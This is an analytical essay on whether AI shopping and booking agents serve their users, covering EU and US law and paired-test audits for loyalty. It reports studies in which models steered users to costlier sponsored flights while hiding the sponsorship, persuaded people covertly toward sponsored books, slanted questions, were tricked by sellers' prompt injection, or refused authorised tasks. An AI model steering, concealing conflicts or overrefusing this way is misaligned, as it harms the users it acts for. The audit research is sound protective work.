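In February 2020, before the European Union had any AI-specific rules, the European Commission published a white paper proposing binding requirements for high-risk AI systems and a voluntary label for the rest. Later that year, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, recommended in its *Additional Comments on the “White Paper”* that conformity assessments of high-risk systems consider whether the system is disloyal to its user.

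### A proposal to assess loyalty before sale

The white paper already counted some "immaterial" harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, as reasons to regulate AI. The Institute wanted to add the harm done by a system that secretly serves someone other than its owner or customer. It defined a loyal system as one that minimises conflicts of interest, makes them transparent and prioritises users' interests, using a definition that Aguirre, one of the Institute's founders, had published with colleagues earlier that year.

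Its main example is an educational system that recommends reading to a student. Sponsors pay the provider to promote certain opinions, perhaps about the health effects of smokeless nicotine products or the economic effects of lower taxes, while the student assumes that the system picks whatever will help them learn. The system might still teach well enough to pass an ordinary quality test. An assessor would therefore have to find out what its designers built it to achieve, and the Institute warned that even the regulator might not know this.

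The Institute was more lenient about everyday services. A driver who asks a map app for directions expects the shortest or fastest route, but the provider could subtly weight the app to lead drivers past certain businesses. The Institute accepted that a free service may need to earn money this way and asked only that the provider disclose it. If an AI system replaced a person who already had legal duties, such as a financial adviser, the company using it would owe customers the same duties as before.

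The submission offers no test or pass mark for loyalty, and it assumes that producers will "undoubtedly be aware" of their conflicts because money drives them. A provider knows about a contract with a sponsor, but it may not know that a system trained on engagement has learned to keep users subscribed, as Replika's chatbots apparently did.

The loyalty check would also have applied only to high-risk systems, so it would probably not have covered the map app or a hotel-booking agent. The Institute predicted that companies would lobby to keep the high-risk category small, and recommended several levels of risk, like those used for medical devices.

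### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, does not require any system to serve its user's interests, although it uses most of the procedures that the EU applies to toys. Providers of high-risk systems must complete a conformity assessment, affix the CE marking and monitor their systems after sale. Systems that meet harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the requirements those standards cover.

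The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation comes closest to requiring loyalty. Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

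This ban probably would not cover an agent that books the $180 hotel room for a commission when an equally good one costs $150. The provider could argue that the agent stated the price truthfully and that $30 is not significant harm. Because the ban also covers harm to groups, a regulator could add up the losses of a million users, but it would still have to identify a manipulative or deceptive technique. The ban also requires an impaired decision, which is a poor fit for AI agents because a user who tells an agent to book a room has handed the decision over.

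#### High-risk systems

High-risk systems are either safety components of regulated products, such as lifts, or systems intended for certain listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams. Shopping and hotel booking are not on the list. The Institute's educational system might qualify as high-risk if a school used it to evaluate pupils and steer their learning, but probably not if a student used it at home.

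If a school did use it, the provider would have to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, check its training data for bias, keep automatic logs, give the school instructions, allow for human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy and cybersecurity. The technical file would also have to state what the system is "designed to optimise for", so an official who read an honest entry could discover the sponsors' influence. But the Act does not require the provider to optimise for the pupils' education. An official may also never open the file, because providers of educational systems assess themselves without a notified body.

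Standards cannot supply the missing loyalty requirement. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, but not conflicts of interest. A committee could still write a loyalty standard, but companies that followed it would gain no presumption of conformity, because a harmonised standard creates that presumption only for requirements in the law.

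The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements as part of the digital omnibus, mainly because the standards were late. The requirements had been due to apply in August 2026. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The ban on manipulation remains in force, as does the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, which has applied since August 2, 2026. A chatbot can comply with that duty without revealing who pays its provider.

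Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that the gap exists because the Act sorts systems by their intended use and addresses harms that legislators identified in advance. An agent that steers its user towards products that earn its provider a commission may not fit any of the Act's categories.

#### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

EU consumer law fills part of the gap. Since 2022 it has required companies to disclose when someone has paid for a higher ranking in search results, and a higher commission can count as payment. The Institute wanted a similar disclosure from map apps. The rule works for an agent that displays a ranked list of hotels, but less well for one that books a room without showing a list.

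The Commission is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act to address manipulative interface design, addictive features and unfair personalisation. It consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The Parliament and member states would then have to agree on a text, so the rules are unlikely to apply for several years. They could well cover a chatbot that uses emotional blackmail to stop people from cancelling. Hidden commissions are a different problem, because an agent can earn them without a manipulative interface.

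### The AI AGENT Act

The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft released on June 29, comes much closer to making loyalty a condition of market access. Warner introduced the bill on July 21 as S. 5051. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists him as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Commerce Committee the same day. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the same main features in both versions, including registration, duties that users cannot waive, and a presumption of compliance for certified agents.

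The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a summary of the draft, calls the agents' legal obligations "fiduciary-like", but neither "loyalty" nor "fiduciary" appears in the draft itself.

#### Registration in return for access

The draft would give people the right to appoint a "custodial user agent", an AI agent that shops, posts or changes settings for them on online platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. These platforms would have to maintain an interface through which independent agents could act on the same terms as the user, and could not design it to keep those agents out. When it released the draft, the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) noted that his ACCESS Act, which he has been introducing since 2019, would also let people appoint a trusted service to manage their social media settings.

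Providers would have to register with the FTC before their agents could use these interfaces. The FTC could let them register by attesting to their own compliance. The FTC or an outside certification body would have 180 days to evaluate the registration. Under the draft's wording, access depends on registering, not on the result of the evaluation, so an agent might shop for millions of people for almost six months before anyone had checked it.

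The registration rule is also broader than necessary. It covers people who run an agent only for themselves, so a programmer who built a private shopping agent would have to register with a federal agency even though no one else's interests were involved.

A provider that accepted the duties would gain access to platforms that might otherwise shut its agents out. This is a stronger incentive than the label the EU's digital omnibus would offer data intermediaries. But a provider would have to accept the duties only to use the interfaces, not to sell agents. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents that control a user's web browser and visit a platform as if they were the user. If such agents fell outside the definition of a custodial user agent, their providers could avoid the duties by not using the interfaces.

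#### The duties

An agent would be forbidden to act in any way that benefits it to the user's detriment, causes the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or is inconsistent with the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It would also have to act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person.

These duties cover the commission-driven hotel booking much better than the Data Care Act does, because they apply to purchases themselves and a $30 loss is enough. They also cover the overpriced purchase in Riedl and Desai's example.

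The ban on self-interest has a drafting flaw. It covers actions that benefit "the custodial user agent", which the draft defines as software, and software cannot receive a commission. A court would probably read the phrase to include the provider, because otherwise the ban would have almost no effect. Legislators could remove the doubt by explicitly naming the provider.

The draft is more permissive about profits than fiduciary law is. Suppose both hotel rooms cost $150, and the agent booked the one whose hotel secretly paid the agent's provider a commission. Cedar's clients could recover a secret fee without showing any loss, but this user has suffered no detriment. The FTC would have to argue that users reasonably expect their agents not to take secret commissions. The section-by-section summary makes that argument harder, because it says affiliate links, which pay a website for referring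 a buyer, may be acceptable as long as the agent does not put its own interests above the user's. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), the press release for the introduced bill, describes the bill as requiring agents to act in users' best interests. The draft's duties are narrower, since most of them are prohibitions.

The draft is stricter than fiduciary law on consent. Cedar could have kept its fee with its clients' informed consent, but a user could not waive an AI agent's duties through a contract, terms of service or any other form of consent. Terms that conflict with the duties would also not affect what a user can reasonably expect. Providers therefore could not escape the duties through the disclaimers that Greenwood found in AI companies' consumer terms. But a user who fully understood a conflict of interest could not accept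 it in exchange for a cheaper service if it involved one of the forbidden acts.

The draft would also bar an agent from collecting, using or sharing a user's data except as reasonably necessary for the services the user had delegated to it. It would forbid using, sharing or keeping the data for advertising, behavioural profiling, sale or "any other secondary commercial purpose". The GDPR can allow a provider to use data for advertising if the user consents, but the draft would not. A provider that studied its users' bookings to decide where to open a hotel would be in breach, and one that used them to train its next model might be too.

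An agent would have to keep real-time records of its actions and give them to the user on request, except any the user had told it to delete. Those records would show that it booked the $180 room, but the draft does not require them to include the $150 room it rejected or the commission it earned. An agent could pass its authority to another company's AI system only with the user's express, specific and revocable permission, and that system would then owe the user the same duties.

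#### Removal from the register and fines

The FTC could remove a provider from the register for breaking these duties, but the draft is unclear about how many breaches that would take. One part allows removal if a provider's agent "has violated" a duty, while another attributes a "pattern or practice" of violations to the provider. Warner's summary refers to repeat violations. Some tolerance for isolated errors seems necessary for software that makes millions of purchases, because otherwise the FTC could soon remove any provider.

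The FTC would treat a breach as a violation of one of its consumer protection rules and count each affected user separately. The maximum civil penalty for each violation was $53,088 in 2025. If an agent overcharged 1,000 people by $30 each, they would lose $30,000 in total, but the maximum penalty would be about $53 million. Such penalties are a good way to address small losses, which rarely justify a lawsuit. But under existing law, the FTC can collect them only if a company knew its conduct was prohibited, or the circumstances fairly implied that it knew. A provider that was unaware its agent had learned to favour large hotel chains might not have to pay.

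Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft does not give them a right to sue. The FTC can ask a court to order refunds for violations of its rules, which might return the $30 to each user. That would compensate the users, but it would not establish what the court held in *FHR*, that a disloyal profit belongs to the person betrayed.

### How the bill compares with EU product law

Warner's draft has a counterpart for most of the steps that the teddy bear goes through under EU law.

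| Function | The teddy bear | The AI AGENT Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | No parts that a small child could swallow or inhale | No benefit to the agent at the user's expense, no foreseeable harm, no misuse of data |
| Standard | EN 71-1, with its twisting and pulling tests | Standards published by a recognised certification body, plus federal protocols for identity, permissions and records |
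| Assessment | By the manufacturer or a notified body, before sale | Self-attestation if the FTC allows it, then evaluation by the FTC or a certification body within 180 days |
| Presumption of conformity | For a toy that follows a harmonised standard | For an agent with a current certificate |
| Market surveillance | National inspectors buy and test toys | The FTC regularly assesses compliance and receives complaints |
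| Recall | The manufacturer takes back the bears and offers buyers a remedy | The FTC removes the provider from the register |

The standard is the weakest counterpart, because the draft leaves certification bodies to write their own standards for loyalty. Within 180 days of the law's enactment, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, would have to identify open protocols for agents or publish its own. These would cover subjects such as proving an agent's identity, limiting and withdrawing its permissions, and recording its actions, but loyalty is not on the list. The draft requires only that the certification bodies' standards "meet or exceed" the legal duties. A certification body could require paired tests and access to commission contracts, or it could accept a written policy against favouritism.

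The same organisation would therefore write the standard and decide whether an agent met it, whereas a notified body normally tests toys against a standard that someone else wrote. The FTC could recognise several certification bodies, and providers might then choose the most lenient. The draft bars a certification body from getting most of its revenue from any single provider or platform, but a body could still get 40% from one company and the rest from that company's competitors. TÜV Rheinland's failure to examine PIP's business records shows why the FTC should specify minimum checks before it recognises any certification body.

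Certification would create a rebuttable presumption that the AI agent complied with all its duties, including the open-ended duty to respect reasonable expectations. Meeting a harmonised toy standard creates a narrower presumption, limited to the hazards the standard covers. A teddy bear that passes a pull test, for example, is not presumed to have safe dye. A certificate for an AI agent should likewise create a presumption only for the duties the certification body has tested.

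Removal from the register also does less than a recall. It would shut all the provider's agents out of the large platforms' interfaces, which could ruin a shopping service. But it would not reverse purchases or repair the agents, which could still operate on smaller websites.

If Congress passed the bill, the FTC would have a year to write detailed regulations. The law would take effect when the FTC finished them or at the end of that year, whichever came first. If the FTC missed its deadline, agents would owe the duties before it had explained how to comply with them.

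### Criticism of the bill

In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Ellen Goodman (2026) welcomes the bill's aims but doubts that anyone can yet verify compliance. Goodman, a Rutgers law professor who led the writing of a 2024 federal report on AI accountability, points out that inspectors would need reliable records of what an agent did and why. An AI system's written account of its reasoning does not reliably explain its behaviour. When several agents work together, investigators may be unable to trace a bad outcome to any one of them. Goodman thinks the technical gap would not be fatal if institutions were strong enough to push auditors and providers to close it.

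The lack of audit technology matters less for some duties than for others. An auditor can check contracts and accounts to see whether hotels pay the provider, without understanding how the agent reasons. Proving that a commission influenced a particular booking is harder, and the missing technology would matter most there.

Goodman also asks how an agent could know what its user wants. Shoppers weigh price and quality against status, ethics and taste, and their preferences may conflict. If an agent has to guess, a plausible mistake may look just like favouritism. An agent that booked the more expensive hotel might have inferred from past trips that the user likes quiet rooms, or the commission might have influenced it. A paired test could help separate these explanations, but inspectors applying the duty to meet "reasonable expectations" would still face many cases in which nobody knows what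 the user would have chosen.

Her third concern is the FTC. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the President's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies such as the FTC. Goodman worries in particular about the registration requirement. An agency under political pressure could delay a disfavoured company's registration or ignore complaints about a favoured one. Outside certification bodies would offer limited protection, because the FTC would decide which ones to recognise. Private lawsuits would not depend on the FTC, but the draft does not provide for them.

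Goodman is less worried about free speech than critics of information fiduciaries were. Because the bill deals mainly with commerce, it avoids the most serious First Amendment objections. This focus on commerce also leaves platforms free to favour their own interests elsewhere, for example in choosing which posts to promote.

#### Who pays for a mistake

Davis Wright Tremaine identifies a different gap. The bill gives an agent authority to act for a user but does not settle when the agent's actions legally bind the user. In the firm's example, someone asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one that costs much more than expected. The agent may have misunderstood, exceeded its authority or followed instructions that a seller had hidden on a web page, an attack known as prompt injection. The bill does not divide the loss among the user, the hotel, the platform and the provider.

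Most of these failures are not disloyalty, because the provider gains nothing when a seller tricks its agent. The duty of care is therefore more relevant than the ban on self-interest. But the user loses the money either way and may be unable to tell whether the provider was disloyal or its agent was tricked. The draft leaves part of the problem to a working group of federal agencies, which would develop proposals to protect businesses and the government from agents' fraud, misuse and mistakes, but its mandate does not mention consumers.

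The firm also expects the duties to push providers from advertising towards subscriptions or flat fees. Aguirre and colleagues wanted this kind of change, in which the provider's income no longer depends on what the assistant recommends. The shift might also lead sellers to spend their advertising budgets on influencing agents. A regulator would then have to decide when a product page written to appeal to an AI agent becomes unlawful interference.

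### A fiduciary duty for developers too

Genasci Smith and colleagues, writing for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI in August 2026, prefer to classify companies as fiduciaries outright, especially in high-stakes areas such as finance and healthcare. The companies would have to act in users' best interests within the delegated task and disclose any conflicts of interest. Limiting the duty to that task makes it more manageable. An agent booking a hotel would have to choose one in the user's best interests, but it would not have to advise the user to stay home and save for retirement.

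They reject disclosure as a complete solution because a notice helps only people who have the time and skill to assess it and a decent alternative if they dislike what they read.

Warner's draft covers only companies that operate or offer agents. A travel agency that built a booking agent on another company's model would therefore be responsible for a bias that only the model's developer could correct, much as it would be under the GDPR. The Stanford proposal would give the developer a duty as well. The two companies could then blame each other, so a statute would need to specify which checks each must run.

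The proposal by Genasci Smith and colleagues would need Congress, federal regulators and technical standards bodies to act together. Without a new law, the FTC can already stop unfair or deceptive practices. Its AI cases in 2024 concerned exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims for its "AI lawyer", but it has also used its unfairness power against manipulative website design and excessive data collection by phone apps. Its guidelines on endorsements require disclosure of connections that might affect how much weight people give a recommendation. Genasci Smith and colleagues think these guidelines should in theory apply to AI agents, though it is unclear how regulators would enforce them when an agent acts on its own.

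Steering users toward products that pay a commission could well meet the legal test for unfairness, which requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The FTC has long accepted that a small loss to many people can be a substantial injury, and users cannot avoid steering they cannot see. But the FTC would have to discover the practice and prove the injury after the fact. Its existing powers do not require anyone to check an agent before release.

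### State laws

Most American states have regulated specific uses of AI, such as deepfakes and political advertising. Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI systems in 2024, but repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, its replacement narrows companies' obligations to transparency and limits consumers' rights.

North Carolina's Senate Bill 624, introduced in 2025, would combine a duty of loyalty with product regulation. It would bar companies from designing chatbots in ways that significantly conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them, wording close to that of Richards and colleagues' model statute. It would also require a licence for chatbots that deal substantially with health information. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, sets specific rules instead. Operators must tell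 users they are talking to an AI system if they might otherwise be misled, have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and remind users known to be minors to take breaks. An inspector can check compliance with each rule, but a companion app could follow them all and still be designed to keep lonely people paying.

Congress may stop states from experimenting further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care concerns competence and preventing harm. An agent could meet it by booking a safe, comfortable hotel while its provider kept a secret commission. Warner's draft would override only state laws that were inconsistent with it, so a state could probably add a stricter rule,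 such as a ban on commissions. If the negotiators' bill passed with a broad override, states could lose that option without a federal duty of loyalty to replace it.

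## What can an auditor learn by testing how the system behaves?

Warner's draft would leave certification bodies to decide how to test an AI agent for loyalty. The simplest method is a black-box audit, in which the auditor sends the system requests and studies its answers without seeing the model's internals, its training or the provider's business records. In 2026 researchers ran many such tests on shopping and travel assistants.

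### A paired test on the hotel agent

Suppose an assessor wants to know whether commissions influence the hotel agent. The assessor writes 1,000 booking requests, each with a choice between two equally good hotels, such as A at $180 and B at $150. The agent handles every request twice. In one run hotel A pays the provider a 12% commission, and in the other it pays nothing. Everything else stays the same. The results might look like this:

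| | With the commission, books A | With the commission, books B |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the commission, books A** | 110 | 50 |
| **Without the commission, books B** | 90 | 750 |

In 860 pairs the agent made the same choice both times. In 90 pairs it switched towards hotel A when the commission was on, and in 50 it switched away. Because AI agents vary their answers, even one that ignored commissions would sometimes switch, but it should do so about equally often in each direction. The agent booked A in 16% of the runs without the commission and 20% of the runs with it, a shift of 4 percentage points.

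To see whether chance could explain the shift, the assessor calculates its standard error. If *b* pairs switch towards A, *c* switch away and there are *n* pairs in total, then:

shift = (*b* − *c*) / *n* = 40 / 1,000 = 0.04

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = √138.4 / 1,000 ≈ 0.0118

The 95% interval for the shift is about 1.7 to 6.3 points, which is 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. If commissions had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 90 to 50 would occur in about one test in 1,000.

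With 100 pairs in the same proportions, nine would switch towards A and five away. The estimated shift would still be 4 points, but chance alone produces a split at least that uneven about 42% of the time. A provider could therefore pass a badly designed test by keeping it small. To prevent this, the regulator should require the provider to show that the shift is below a set limit, instead of accepting a failure to find one. If the limit were 2 points, even the 1,000-pair test would be inconclusive, because 2 lies inside the interval, and the provider would have to run more pairs. At this rate of switching, about 5,400 pairs would narrow the interval to one point either side, which is feasible with software but would be impractical with a human broker.

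Each net switch costs a user $30, so the average loss is $1.20 a booking. That is too little for any user to sue over, but across a million bookings users would lose $1.2 million, and the provider would earn $864,000 more in commissions than it would with an unbiased agent.

#### Varying the price

The result also depends on the prices the assessor chooses. At $180 and $150, the test would miss an agent that values a dollar for its provider as much as a dollar for its user. But if the assessor lowered A's price in steps, this agent would switch to A at about $170, nearly 14% above the $150 alternative, because the commission would then start to exceed the user's extra cost.

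In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) used a method like this to measure how sellers' wording influences AI shoppers. They showed seven models pairs of closely matched headphones or coffee machines and added a sentence to one product's description, such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." They then raised that product's price in steps until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, models chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time in six of the conditions tested, so the effect looked equally strong in all six. But the price premium needed to offset it ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The study did not test commissions, but a regulator could use the same method to express a provider's bias in money.

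The models also tended to choose whichever product came first, so the researchers put the promoted product first in exactly half the trials. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found that, in longer lists, AI agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle, and that the effect of position on their final choices depended on how much reasoning effort they used. An assessor therefore has to vary the order of the hotels and test the agent at the settings consumers get. The requests also need to vary. Buecheler and colleagues warn that using only six product pairs in each category, as they did, can make the intervals too narrow.

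### Sponsored flights

The most detailed evidence on commissions comes from *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 models from seven families as flight-booking assistants. Each model worked for a company that earned commission from certain airlines, and its instructions encouraged but did not require it to prioritise those airlines. It had to recommend either a sponsored flight or an unsponsored one at roughly half the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of user. They chose the sponsoring airlines at random so that a model's preference for a particular brand would not distort the results.

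Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 70% for Qwen 3 Next, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. Providers have since released newer models, so these figures don't show which company's assistant is most loyal today. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to users who seemed well-off and 49% of the time to users who seemed poor. An auditor who tested with only one kind of customer would miss this difference.

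In another experiment, users asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. Grok 4.1 Fast always brought up a sponsored alternative. When models brought one up, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average and left out the price in 21%. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, so an assessor who checked only for accuracy would have passed every model.

*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the researchers told the models to treat some airlines as sponsors. It argues that the study shows that models follow instructions, not that ChatGPT or Gemini steers real travellers. This is a fair point about the consumer products, but it is still worrying for a regulator that a hint in instructions users never see can have such a large effect. A certificate for the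 underlying model would be worth little, because any company building on it could add a similar hint. The assessor has to test the finished service with the instructions its provider uses.

The blog also suggests that a wealthier traveller might reasonably pay more for a better airline. In the study, the sponsored flight was always the expensive one, so a model that assumed rich people prefer expensive flights would have recommended it to them more often even without a sponsor. Wu and colleagues measured how often models chose the sponsored flight. A paired test would also run the same request without the sponsorship, which would separate the sponsorship's effect from that of the assumption about wealth.

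In follow-up experiments, the researchers told the models to act only in the customer's interest. Many then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. An assessor therefore can't rely on reading a provider's instructions, even if they demand loyalty. The researchers also tried commission rates of 1%, 10% and 20%, and found that the models responded less consistently to the rate than to the cost to the user. A biased agent might make the same choice at 10% as at 20%, so the assessor should compare a commission with no commission.

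Davood Wadi and Yu Ma studied a related influence in *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026). Li (2026) reports in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* that they varied which party the shopping agent worked for. According to their subtitle, this role assignment "induces sponsorship bias". If so, an assessor must also test the agent in the same stated role it has in the service on sale.

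#### Repeating the study

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight study on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and two older OpenAI models from the original study. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, and the OpenAI models 53%, so the main finding held up.

Getting there was harder than it should have been. Like many such studies, this one used another AI model as a judge to classify the answers. The team's first attempt, based on the published description, went wrong in three ways:

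- One judge used up its word allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no verdict. The rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7%, when the original results implied about 65%.
- Some models put their answers in a different data field from the one the software read, so it recorded them as blank.
- The judge could read the tested model's private reasoning. It saw the word "sponsoring" there and concluded that the model had told the user. The concealment rate came out at 3% instead of about 96%.

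An honest laboratory could pass a badly biased agent because of a software error. The toy standard EN 71-1 specifies how hard to pull a teddy bear's eye and for how long. A loyalty standard would need to specify the judge, the code and the treatment of missing answers just as precisely. A regulator could also check laboratories by sending them an agent it had deliberately biased.

GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, compared with the 71% that Maier and colleagues calculated from the original paper. They think the most likely explanation is that OpenAI had changed the model behind the name. A certificate for "GPT-4o" could become outdated without anyone noticing.

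The team also found that asking first for a neutral comparison table cut sponsored recommendations to 1% for the open-weight models and to zero for the OpenAI ones. This is useful advice for travellers, but it could mislead an assessor whose test requests all asked for comparisons, because someone who tells an agent to "just book it" would not get the same protection. Users can also face worse harm than an expensive flight. When instructed to promote sponsors that included payday lenders, the two OpenAI models mentioned one to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials.

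### When the user makes the final choice

An assistant can also influence users through conversation, and to test for this the assessor has to study what people do. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 frequent e-book readers. Each participant chose a book from a real catalogue using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. The last column of the table gives the average share of each participant's suspected promotions that were actually sponsored, counting participants who noticed no bias as zero.

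| How participants saw sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promotions correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

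Persuasion nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book, and the labels did not significantly reduce its effect. This weakens the case for rules that rely on disclosure. For example, a regulator that required 80% of users to understand who was paying could not assume that a label would meet that standard.

Whether the participants were worse off is less clear. Afterwards they could keep their book or exchange it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. This measured harm only crudely, because someone who valued the book at more than a dollar might still have preferred the one they would otherwise have chosen. The researchers also picked the sponsored books at random, so these were on average as good as the rest, whereas hotel A costs $30 more. When participants learned which books were sponsored, a net 5% or so of those in the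 persuasion groups gave up their book. The change in the search group was small and not statistically significant.

Warner's draft bans self-interest only when the user suffers a detriment, so the FTC might still be unable to prove a breach even if an experiment like this one showed that a chatbot changed people's choices.

#### Asking a convenient question

An assistant can also steer users through the questions it asks. In Li's simulation, one AI model asked a shopper about their preferences, and a separate recommender chose between two products. The recommender had no information about which product was sponsored. A mild hint that the platform would benefit from one product had no effect on the choices. But when Li instructed the first model to ask about the sponsored product's main advantage and leave out its rival's, the share of sponsored choices rose from 40% to 70% across 40 cases.

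The simulation shows that an assessor who tested only the recommender would miss the bias, so the paired test has to turn the commission on and off for the whole conversation. It does not show that real platforms have this bias, because the shoppers and their preferences were artificial and the harmful instruction was explicit. An AI judge might also miss the bias. In a sample of 20 conversations with slanted questions, the judge found every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said, although five were clearly worse for the shopper than the best option.

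### Tests that score loyalty directly

Other researchers have tried to score an agent against a list of duties. For the Stanford project on loyal agents, Greenwood gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini a contract setting out its duties and tested it on 40 consumer scenarios and seven business ones. An AI judge passed 33 of the 40 consumer responses and all the business ones. Greenwood highlights failures in which the model was too cautious and refused tasks the user had authorised.

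The consumer pass rate of 82.5% is very weak evidence of how the agent handles conflicts of interest. Only two of the 40 consumer scenarios and one of the business scenarios tested whether payments from sellers influenced the agent. The model passed all three, but an agent that favoured its provider half the time would still pass both consumer scenarios a quarter of the time. Greenwood reports these numbers and says that the pass rates describe this particular set of scenarios. A company that advertised the result as "82.5% loyal" would mislead its customers. A regulator should therefore require a separate result for each duty, along with the number of scenarios that tested it.

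*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) shows how much a laboratory can test once someone has written down what the user wants. AI agents negotiated refunds, bills and sales for simulated users. Each user had a limit the agent had to stay within, and some also had documents it could share only with permission or facts it had to keep private. The other side followed a fixed script, so software could check for breaches without an AI judge. Across 17 open-weight models, 48% of the agreements breached at least one duty, with rates for individual models ranging from 18% to 96%.

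Obedience and confidentiality are well suited to this kind of test. Loyalty is harder to test, and Liu defines it narrowly. An agent breaches it only by accepting terms worse than the user's current limit. By that measure, an agent told to book a hotel "under $200" would be loyal even if it chose the $180 hotel for a commission. The agents in the study also had no provider with interests of its own.

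### What consumers see

The results of a laboratory test may not match what people get at home. In September 2026 a team led by researchers at Maastricht University put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, asking each question three times through the consumer websites (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026, *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*). They also sent the questions to ChatGPT and Gemini through the companies' developer interfaces (APIs), which let outside software use a model directly.

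The recommended products often changed between repeated requests. For 27% to 40% of the questions, depending on the service, some answers to the same question called a product the "best" and others did not. ChatGPT used the wording of personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews.

The consumer websites and developer interfaces differed even more. As soon as a website had answered a question, the researchers sent the same question to the matching developer interface. On average, only 12.0% of the source websites that appeared in either answer appeared in both for ChatGPT, and 14.8% for Gemini. This gives good reason to doubt that tests through a developer interface show how the consumer service behaves, although different sources do not necessarily lead to different recommendations, and the study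 did not test whether advertising influenced the answers.

This is a practical problem for certification, because thousands of paired tests are easiest to run through the developer interface. A regulator could instead require the provider to build a test copy of its consumer service in which commissions can be switched on and off. Inspectors would then make unannounced bookings from ordinary accounts to check that the public version behaved like the copy. Without those bookings, a provider could give the assessor a copy that behaved better than the public version, much as PIP hid its industrial silicone before announced visits.

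The certificate would also have to specify the model version, the provider's instructions, the outside tools and the dates of the tests. A laboratory can learn something about every toy bear from a production line by pulling on one bear's eye, but one answer from an AI agent is weak evidence even about its next answer. The certificate should therefore be based on a rate measured across many answers, and it should expire when the provider makes a significant change.

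### Promises about advertising

Providers have already made claims that such tests could check. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026 and by the end of August reported annualized revenue of $1 billion from them, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026). OpenAI states that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found the advertisements below the answer and separate from its text. This finding supports the claim that users can tell the advertisements from the answer, but it does not establish that the answer would have been the same without the advertiser.

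OpenAI could test that directly by running the same questions with the advertising system on and off. An outside auditor can't control the system but may be able to approximate the test. Ji and colleagues report that when OpenAI launched the advertisements, free users could opt out of them in return for fewer messages a day. An auditor could open several hundred free accounts, opt a random half of them out and compare how often each group received a recommendation for an advertiser's product. The comparison would work only if both groups used the same model. Comparing free accounts with paid ones would be less reliable, because the subscription might change the model as well as the advertising.

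If the test showed an influence, the regulator would have a fairly simple case, because the company had promised there was none. The SEC's case against Schwab also relied on what Schwab had told its clients. But unless a law required such a promise, a company could avoid this kind of case by not making one.

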